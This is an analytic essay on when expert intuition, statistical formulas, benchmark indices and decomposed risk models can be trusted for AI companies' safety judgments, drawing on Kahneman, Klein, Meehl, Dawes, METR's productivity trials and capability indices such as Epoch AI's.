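Kahneman learned early that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. He assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so weak and repetitive evidence can make people very confident. A committee could be overconfident for this reason when it sees ten similar benchmark scores agree.

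The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in *Competence in experts* (1992) and argued that experts' competence depends on features of their task. He considered this theory similar to cognitive continuum theory but with new components. He found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, but experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful fields tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of repetition and good feedback, and the things their experts judged did not keep changing.

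AI systems keep changing because developers replace them every few months. An analyst who handles misuse alerts also judges human intentions, so her work is more like an intelligence analyst's than a grain inspector's. But Shanteau's comparison of professions cannot show which feature matters most, because professions differ in many ways.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of James Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts judge well and one of professions whose experts judge poorly. Kahneman and Klein concluded that expertise usually covers only some of a professional's tasks. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A company should therefore check whether intuition can be trusted for each kind of judgment separately, even when the same person makes them all.

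### How a decision can hide its own outcome

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people receive accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, Hogarth (2002) pointed out that people in a wicked environment can become more confident in beliefs that are wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them, so each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

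A misuse analyst could make a milder version of the same mistake. She might restrict an innocent user's account, see him open another under a false name out of annoyance, and take the false name as proof that he had been misusing the system.

More often, a decision prevents the outcome from appearing. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A judge can find out whether a released defendant commits another crime, but never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

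A committee that blocks AI systems is in the same position. Suppose it releases 70 systems and blocks 30, and two of the released systems turn out to be dangerous. The committee can see that it was right about 68 of the 70 it released, or 97%. Its total across all 100 systems could be anywhere from 68 correct decisions, if every blocked system was harmless, to 98, if every one was dangerous, and its records would be the same in either case.

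Keeping records for longer doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a decision-maker can choose among many scoring rules, but all of them accept the same kind of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The records will therefore contain only successes, however long the decision-maker keeps them.

The gap also affects misuse alerts. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media content moderation, probably the closest established parallel, among the fields with this problem. An analyst who wrongly restricts an account may find out when the owner appeals, but if she wrongly dismisses an alert, she will probably hear nothing, so she could gradually learn to dismiss too many.

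Researchers have found partial remedies. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may let through a case that another would have blocked. If a company assigned alerts to its analysts at random and followed up the cases that lenient analysts let through, it could use those cases to estimate what the strict analysts were blocking. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases on which experts consistently agree, in effect treating the shared verdict as the missing outcome. That works only if the experts are right, which is what a company checking its threshold committee wants to find out.

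### Deciding in minutes

Some decisions leave no time for a formal model or a panel. Klein and his colleagues interviewed commanders of firefighting crews and expected to hear that they compared two options at a time. The commanders usually considered only one. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision, and in *Decision Making in Action* Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) set out how it works:

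1. The commander recognizes the situation as a familiar type. With the type come achievable goals, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical response.
2. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the response and looks for anything that could go wrong.
3. If he finds a flaw, he changes the response. If he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical response.
4. If events violate his expectations, he reconsider what type of situation he is in.

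In one case, a commander saw a fire in a basement laundry chute but no smoke at the front of the building. He judged that the fire had just started and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that it had already spread past them, and he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He recognized that the fire was engulfing the whole building, so he stopped fighting it and ordered a search for residents. Everyone got out, although the building was gutted.

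The strategy suits such decisions because it gives the commander a workable action almost immediately, and he could lose control of the fire while looking for the best one. Experienced city commanders used it at 80% of 156 decision points, and design engineers, who were under no time pressure, used it at 60% of theirs. These figures show that the strategy is common among experienced people, but not that it led to better decisions than another would have.

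Klein also described when recognition fails. The decision-maker may lack the experience to think of a good response first, or may be unable to foresee its pitfalls. Recognition can also lead to tunnel vision, which is dangerous when the task is to find the worst thing an enemy might do. Deciding how much harm an AI system could enable is a task of that kind, and the committee has weeks to do it, so the success of fire commanders does not justify relying on recognition.

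In another of Klein's cases, an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a plane that had seemed to prepare for landing and then fled west. He tried to imagine a legitimate pilot behaving like that, could not, and decided to force the plane down. It was a Libyan airliner. Klein found it hard, even in retrospect, to name a better strategy, but the general's conclusion depended on how many innocent explanations he could think of in the time he had. This weakness matters for misuse alerts, because an analyst who can't think of an honest reason for a user's question is also relying on her imagination.

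Klein saw no need to teach people to decide by recognition, because they already do it. He recommended training people to recognize situations, describe them to colleagues and imagine how an action will unfold. An AI company could do this with drills in which staff respond to replays of past attacks or to staged faults in a training run, and then learn what was really happening.

Stopping rules agreed in advance can cover situations that staff have never practiced. A company might require the engineer on duty to pause a training run whenever the system tries to contact an outside server, whatever she thinks the reason is. The people who write the rule can spend weeks on it, while the engineer only has to recognize that it applies. Standing doctrine similarly helped determine when fire commanders should switch to search and rescue, although Klein did not measure how much it helped. Such rules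 should favor reversible actions like pausing, since the company can restart a run the next day but can't recover a stolen system.

### What programmers believed about their own speed

Experts can receive constant feedback on their work and still misjudge an important fact about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, demonstrated this with a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers mainly used the code editor Cursor with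 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the programmers believed it had taken 80. The margin of error ran from 2% to 39% more time, so even at the low end AI slowed the programmers down, though they believed it had sped them up.

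A likely explanation is that programmers soon learn whether their code works, but do each task only once and never see how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, courts never see what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the programmers had reported for each task, which suggests that keeping records can reveal a pattern that the people doing the work don't notice.

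Becker and colleagues asked programmers to assess their own performance, not to judge a risk, so extending the result to threshold committees is an inference. The slowdown applies only to tools from early 2025. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both margins of error extended to a 9% slowdown.

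METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial admitted to doing the same.

The programmers may have been better at telling which tasks AI would speed up than at judging by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second experiment and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

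Self-reported gains have risen far above these measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey and the experiments covered different people and tools, so the gap doesn't measure overconfidence. But METR also examined seven respondents who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the public output of only two, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR leans toward thinking that knowing about the first trial had made them more realistic, though it says the evidence is weak.

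### The check applied to AI work

The answers to the three questions differ greatly among the judgments AI companies make. The entries below are rough and will vary by company.

| Judgment | Past cases per expert | Delay before the outcome | Outcome visible whichever way the decision went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a bug is fixed | thousands | minutes | usually |
| Whether a misuse alert is genuine | thousands | days to months | only if someone follows up dismissed alerts |
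| How extensive safeguards should be | a few | months or years | no, because prevented attacks leave little trace |
| Whether a system could cause a catastrophe | a handful at most | years, or never | no, because blocked systems reveal nothing |

Debugging easily passes the three-question test, so an experienced engineer's hunch about where a fault lies deserves attention. Her estimate of how much time AI saves her does not pass. Analysts who triage alerts get frequent practice, but whether they learn from it depends on how much follow-up their company pays for. Judgments about catastrophic risk fail on all three questions.

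When experts lack feedback, a formal model isn't automatically better. Kahneman and Klein note that building a reliable algorithm requires a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases and some assurance that changing conditions won't soon make the algorithm obsolete. Decisions about catastrophic risk meet none of these requirements. But without feedback, nobody can tell whether an expert's experience has taught her anything about catastrophes, and this removes the main reason for deferring to one expert's overall impression.

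### Ways to create feedback

In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, concluded from Hogarth's distinction that "We must build kind systems." AI companies can build such systems for some of their judgments.

For misuse alerts, a company can plant test cases whose answers it already knows. Its staff write pairs of similar conversations, one criminal and one innocent, and add them to an analyst's queue. The analyst learns the answer immediately after she decides, including when she dismisses a case. Ten planted cases a week would give her more than 500 a year. She might only learn to recognize her colleagues' writing, so the company should mix in real cases that investigators have resolved. Investigators should also follow up a random sample of the alerts that analysts dismissed.

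A company can't release a random sample of systems it considers dangerous. It can hire testers to use a system it has blocked from release to attack an isolated network. This would show what the system can do, but not what criminals would have done with it.

Committee members who rule on releases can record predictions that can be checked within months. Each might write down the probability that outside testers will get around the safeguards within 30 days. After a hundred such predictions, the company can check the members' calibration. Good scores on 30-day questions would not show that the members can judge catastrophes. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and then become overconfident about long-term ones.

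Companies can also use a proxy, a measurable short-term outcome that stands in for the one they care about. Becker and colleagues criticize studies that measured programmers' productivity by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can make code longer without making it do more, and programmers can split the same work into smaller pieces.

Estimates of time saved are also imperfect proxies. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) probably overstates the total gain, because transcripts of work with AI leave out the tasks that people do without it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long the work on OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. It cautions that the estimated saving exceeds the real gain in productivity, because some of the code might have been too expensive to write without AI.

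A proxy can also have selective labels, meaning that it is observed in only some cases. Courts use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, but *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that they observe it only among defendants released on bail.

The absence of reported incidents is a particularly bad measure of how well a release committee is doing. A company that never looked for incidents would have none to report, and even a careful company would usually have none in a year without a rare catastrophe. The number of serious flaws that paid outside testers find in a fixed number of hours is a better measure, because the company can't improve it by failing to look for flaws. It still depends on the testers' skill and is a weak guide to how much harm the flaws would cause.

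### Twenty correct rulings in a row

Suppose a committee has made 20 rulings on capability thresholds, all of them correct. This record does little to show whether the committee errs once in 100 rulings or once in 1,000. If each ruling carries the same independent chance of error, a committee with the higher error rate has about an 82% chance of making 20 correct rulings in a row (0.99^20), and one with the lower rate has about a 98% chance. A manager who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still put the chance of the higher one at about 45%.

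A committee that gets one ruling in ten wrong on average has a 12% chance of getting 20 right in a row. Among 100 such committees, about 12 would have a perfect record and might attribute it to skill. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* includes reproducible performance in its definition of expertise. When errors are rare, 20 rulings are too few to establish that.

The committee would need 299 correct rulings in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1 in 100. At ten rulings a year, that would take 30 years, and by then the systems in the early rulings would be long obsolete. The calculation also assumes that the committee learns the outcome of every ruling, but it doesn't see what a blocked system would have done. If it blocked 12 of the first 20 systems, it has only eight outcomes to learn from, and a committee with an error rate of 1 in 100 would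 get all eight right 92% of the time.

An analyst who receives ten planted alerts a week could review 299 in about seven months. Nobody can stage 299 realistic catastrophes, so a committee's clean record gives a company very little reason to trust the committee's intuition about them.

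## Whether the indicators overlap, and when a simple index beats expert judgment

A company whose committee has no informative record can still use its test results. The next step is to check how much those results overlap. Hammond listed numerous, overlapping cues among the conditions that favor intuition. But overlap also reduces the harm that bad weights do to a crude formula, which helped the highway engineers' formulas outperform their judgments by eye on the beauty of roads.

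Heavy overlap is therefore a reason to add the cues up, if someone has recorded them and knows whether each one indicates higher or lower risk. The case for intuition is stronger when the important cues have not been recorded. Decades of research on prediction fit this view, although nearly all of it concerns human patients, students and employees.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) opened the debate. It compared a clinician's overall judgment with a statistical formula or table as ways of combining information about a person. Meehl found about 20 studies, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole, and the clinicians clearly predicted better in at most one of them.

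*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analyzed 136 studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were, and it was larger when the evidence included an interview.

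The gap between formulas and experts is wider in hiring. *Mechanical versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which employers had test scores, interview ratings and similar evidence on applicants. Predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.28 when experts combined the evidence in their heads and at 0.44 when a formula combined it. Squaring these correlations shows that the experts' predictions explained about 8% of the variation in performance and the formula's about 19%.

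Experts still did about as well as the formulas in roughly half of the 136 studies that Grove and colleagues analyzed, and clearly did better in eight. In 1996, Grove and Meehl found no profession or subject that those eight shared, and attributed the results to chance and to the experts' having information that the formula lacked. An engineer who has worked with an AI system for weeks may likewise have noticed something that no benchmark measures. The company can ask her to rate it and add her rating to the index as another cue, which is safer than letting her adjust the total freely.

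Karelaia and Hogarth's review of lens model studies helps explain why formulas predict better than judges. The judges' knowledge, their consistency and the predictability of their tasks each averaged about 0.8. If the typical judge were perfectly consistent, as a formula is, accuracy would be roughly 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) instead of the 0.56 that judges averaged.

All these researchers knew the outcomes, so their results are hard to apply to capability thresholds. They fit misuse alerts better. A company could give each alert one point if the account is new, one if the user has triggered earlier alerts, one if the conversation names a real target and one if the user tried to disguise the request. It could then investigate a few hundred alerts and check whether the points or its analysts' verdicts better predicted the findings. If the points did, the company should use them to order the queue.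 It would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because criminals who learn the signs will avoid them.

### Why the weights hardly matter

The formulas in these contests usually had weights that a statistician had fitted to past cases. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan asked in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974) how much would be lost without the fitting. They put the cues on a common scale, pointed each in the right direction and added them up. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave these correlations with the true outcome:

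| What the judges predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat the fitted weights twice. Fitted weights can reflect chance patterns in a small sample, and the Oregon weights were based on only 111 students. The psychiatric data covered 861 patients, enough to estimate good weights. AI companies that want to predict harm have even less data than Oregon did, with a few dozen comparable systems at most and hardly any outcomes.

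Dawes thought people are much better at choosing and coding cues than at combining them. Equal weighting still depends on people choosing and coding the cues well, because adding up irrelevant cues, or counting one in the wrong direction, produces consistently wrong answers.

A short calculation shows what overlap contributes. Suppose there are four cues, each on a scale with the same spread, and every pair of them correlates at r. One analyst gives them equal weights and another weights them 4, 3, 2 and 1. For any two sets of weights w and v, the correlation between the totals is:

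correlation = [(1 − r) Σwv + r Σw Σv] / √{[(1 − r) Σw² + r (Σw)²] × [(1 − r) Σv² + r (Σv)²]}

Here Σwv means multiplying each cue's two weights together and adding the results. That gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. The weights themselves add up to 4 and 10, and their squares to 4 and 30, so the formula reduces to:

correlation = (10 + 30r) / √[(4 + 12r) × (30 + 70r)]

For the last column of the next table, we assume that 4, 3, 2 and 1 are the best possible weights and predict the criterion with an accuracy of 0.80. The accuracy of equal weights is then exactly 0.80 times the correlation between the weighted and equally weighted totals, because the part of the criterion that the best weighted sum doesn't explain is uncorrelated with every cue.

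| Correlation between cues (r) | Correlation between the two totals | Accuracy of equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| 0.56 | 0.984 | 0.787 |
| 0.73 | 0.992 | 0.793 |
| 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.798 |

The cues to a road's beauty correlated at 0.56. Epoch AI measured a median rank correlation of 0.73 among AI benchmarks, so two benchmarks usually rank AI systems in much the same order. At that level of overlap, giving one test four times the weight of another changes accuracy by less than one hundredth of a point.

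However, that median may overstate how much the benchmarks overlap for a committee's purposes. Some benchmarks cover AI systems released over many years, and almost any test will rank a 2025 system above one from 2019. A committee usually has to compare a new system with others released in the same year, and the ranking of those systems may vary more from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI also calculated some of the correlations from as few as five systems.

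### How capability indices are built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores into one number for each AI system. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method estimates how capable the systems are and how difficult the tests are at the same time. Systems take different tests, so a plain average would make a system that took only hard ones look weak.

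Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two systems in that range.

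The calculation can work even when many scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. Two systems that never took the same test can still receive comparable scores if other systems' results link the tests they took.

Item response theory is more elaborate than Dawes's simple sum, but its result is not far from it. In the theory's most basic form, the Rasch model, every question has the same slope. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, covers the theorem that the number of correct answers then holds all the available information about ability. Real benchmarks have unequal slopes, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports something similar from a different method. In the weighted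 sum that captured the most variation in scores, the twelve largest weights were all positive and ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30. That sum captured about half of the variation.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether the index predicted a measure that had not gone into it, METR's estimate of each system's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each comparison included at most 13 systems. Averaging was therefore more reliable than picking a favorite test, at least for predicting performance on other tests, but Ho and colleagues did not try to predict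 harm.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other system relative to them, with a 90% interval. On November 11, 2026, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. Lee had earlier given Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, so a system's score can change without a new test of that system. A company that writes a fixed ECI score into a safety rule would have to specify the edition of the index.

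Anthropic maintains its own version. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes, it combines about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal. Few tests link the internal and public results, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives these figures:

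| AI system | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The first-ranked and last-ranked systems differ by only 2.5 points, while each score's interval is more than 9 points wide. Each interval also extends nearly twice as far above the score as below it, probably because few tests are hard enough to establish an upper limit. For a safety decision, uncertainty above the score is worse than uncertainty below it.

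Anthropic obtained the intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a plain average, this procedure produces a range only about half as wide as drawing entirely new sets of benchmarks would, so the intervals may be too narrow. They also don't establish which system is ahead, because dropping a test can raise or lower all three scores together, and Anthropic did not report how often the order changed. The intervals don't account for the possibility that all the tests measure the wrong thing.

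### What disappears in a single score

An average works well because its cues are correlated, so it largely misses a cue that is unrelated to the others. Suppose three benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.9 and a fourth, which measures how well a system deceives its testers, is unrelated to them. The average of all four would correlate at 0.91 with each of the three but at only 0.33 with the fourth. Adding more correlated benchmarks makes the index steadier but hides the deception score further. In an index of 40 benchmarks, of which 39 correlate with one another at 0.73 and one is unrelated, the average would correlate with the unrelated one at only 0.03.

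Real indices already lose some differences in this way. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar split on its test of multi-week office projects, where Astra scored about 90 points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did worse on presentation quality. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

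The general index also contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. To assess whether Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability, Epoch AI likewise gathered about 15 cyber benchmarks. It concluded that the system was a major advance in developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw. A company that worries about cyberattacks should start from tests like these. But Epoch AI scales its specialized indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than other abilities over the long run.

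How much the gaps matter depends on why benchmark scores rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a high index would be a warning about dangerous abilities that nobody has tested. In a "contingent" world, developers improve each ability through separate work and happen to work on many at once. An untested ability could then be much weaker than the index suggests, or stronger if training had improved it without anyone noticing. The paper reports weak evidence for the contingent world. It found a second pattern in the scores, called "Claudiness", which combines strength at acting on a computer with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Since nobody knows which world is closer to the truth, a company shouldn't use a general index to rule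 out a particular danger.

Saturated tests cause another problem, because large differences in capability barely change scores near the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. In the ARC-AGI example above, a system at 166 should score 98.7% and one at 174 should score 99.8%, a difference that could easily come from a few faulty questions. Epoch AI prevents the worst cases by admitting a system to the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and by September it had stopped running its automated AI research tests because recent systems had passed the best human results.

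Developers can also train a system on problems that resemble the benchmarks, which raises its scores without making it equally capable elsewhere. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, it was particularly impressed by the system's result on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. But METR thought it plausible that training had targeted similar tasks, and the system remained below expert level on tests that required more judgment. Such training could undermine the case for simply adding up scores, because if it raises forty scores together, the benchmarks will overlap even more and statistical checks won't reveal the problem.

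The best protection is to use tasks that developers have not seen. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

### Building an index and checking it

A company can get most of the benefit of an index, and avoid its worst failures, with four steps:

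1. Before testing a new system, staff list the cues and state which direction means more danger. They then measure how the cues correlate among AI systems released within about a year of one another. With only ten systems, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.93, so they should not read much into small differences.
2. They put the cues on a common scale and average them, starting with any that test nearly the same thing. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight in their index. Averaging the five coding tests first prevents coding from counting five times.
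3. They test the average on cases that nobody used to build it. For cyberattack, these could be trials in which volunteers tried to break into a practice network with and without help from earlier AI systems. Staff predict the results from the average, from the best single test, from fitted weights and from specialists' judgments, and keep the average unless another method does clearly better. If no such trials exist, they can check only whether the index predicts other tests, and the committee should know that.
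4. They compare each of the new system's scores with the score its average would lead them to expect. Any cue that departs from the rest by more than it did for earlier systems goes to specialists for separate study, and each dangerous ability has a limit of its own.

The fourth step matters most for rulings on capability thresholds. In a hiring formula, good grades can reasonably make up for a poor interview, but being mediocre at chemistry doesn't make up for a system's ability to break into power stations. If a system scores 0.2 standard deviations above its predecessors on three tests and 3 above them on a hacking test, its average is 0.9, and a company with a limit of 1.5 on the average would release it.

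## Whether the risk can be broken into parts, and how to build and check a formal model

Even a careful index only ranks AI systems. It doesn't tell a company how many more cyberattacks would succeed or how much damage they would do, and the company needs those figures to decide how much protection is worth paying for. A formal model that follows the path from the AI system to the harm can supply them. Before building one, the company should ask:

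- Can specialists list the steps on the path to harm, including the main alternative routes?
- Can they estimate each step better than they could estimate the total?
- Do they know the rule for recombining the steps?

The risk from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, can be broken into parts fairly well. Investigators have studied many attacks, and the yearly harm is the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the average damage per successful attack. The risk of an AI system escaping human control, known as loss of control, cannot be broken down this way because there are no past cases from which to learn the steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that cyberattacks have a widely used catalog of steps and that loss of control has no equivalent.

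### When splitting a question helps

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students to estimate quantities such as the weight of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969. About half, chosen at random, gave a single figure. The others answered prepared questions on topics such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers combined the answers into an estimate. They measured errors as ratios, so an estimate ten times too high or too low has an error of 10.

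In one group of classes, the median error for tobacco was 103 for direct estimates and 2.1 for estimates built from parts. In two other groups the improvement was smaller, from 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7. Splitting the question did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons, and it generally helped most on the questions the students knew least about. The choice of parts may matter too. Eleven students who devised their own parts for two questions did worse on both than eleven who were given prepared parts, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

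Later work found that splitting can also do harm. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and gave them ten questions, again either whole or in parts. These were the typical errors:

| Quantity (true value) | Direct estimate | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year (24.1 million) | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels (4.2 billion) | 46 | 6.9 |
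| Area of the US in square miles (3.5 million) | 34 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made a year, in pairs (23.4 million) | 20 | 16 |
| Men's pants made a year, in pairs (124 million) | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* (16.9 million) | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in one year (4,004) | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year (2,800) | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents (41) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches (3.71) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

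Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the improvement on large, uncertain numbers, because people have little feel for numbers in the millions and can avoid them by working with smaller parts. They had made no prediction for small numbers. Splitting failed badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people were as unsure about each part as about the total, and multiplying the parts compounded their errors.

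MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting an estimate into parts only when people are very uncertain about the total. Their own data show that this is not enough. The middle half of the direct estimates of bank failures spanned a factor of about 40, yet splitting increased the typical error. A company should therefore ask a few specialists to estimate both the total and the parts, and split the question only if they disagree much less about the parts than about the total.

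Most participants in these experiments were students estimating figures that the researchers could look up. Specialists estimating the harm from an AI system face a different problem, and they often have to judge very small probabilities when assessing catastrophes. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to struggle with tiny numbers as they do with huge ones, but tested only the huge ones.

### Five uncertain steps

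Errors in the parts can cancel or compound. If two inputs are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. MacGregor repeated the warning in a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, describing multiplied estimates as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Suppose that a company multiplies five inputs to estimate the yearly harm from AI-aided cyberattacks, and that each input is uncertain by a factor of 3. This means there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product of n inputs is uncertain by a factor of:

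3^√(n + n(n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two errors. If the errors are independent, then r is 0, the exponent is √5, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12. If r is 0.5, the exponent is √15 and the factor is about 70.

Suppose a specialist can estimate the total directly, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30. The five-step model is better than her estimate if the errors in its steps are independent, and worse if they correlate at 0.5. The two methods are equally good at a correlation of about 0.23, so a fairly modest correlation is enough to remove the model's advantage.

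The correlation also affects what the company should prepare for. If its best estimate is $10 million a year, the chance that the true figure exceeds $100 million is about 6% when the errors are independent and 19% when their correlation is 0.5.

Adding detail doesn't solve the problem. The last column below shows the result if the company splits each input in two and can estimate each half to within a factor of 2.

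| Correlation between errors | Five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3 | Ten inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.23 | 30 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 170 |
| 1 | 243 | 1,024 |

The longer model is better only if the errors are almost independent. The company cannot measure their correlation without knowing the true values, but it can look for common causes. If four of the five inputs depend on the same assumption about criminals' skill, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. The company can also check whether specialists who give high figures for one step give high figures for the others. That pattern suggests correlated errors, though the check won't reveal an error that all the specialists share.

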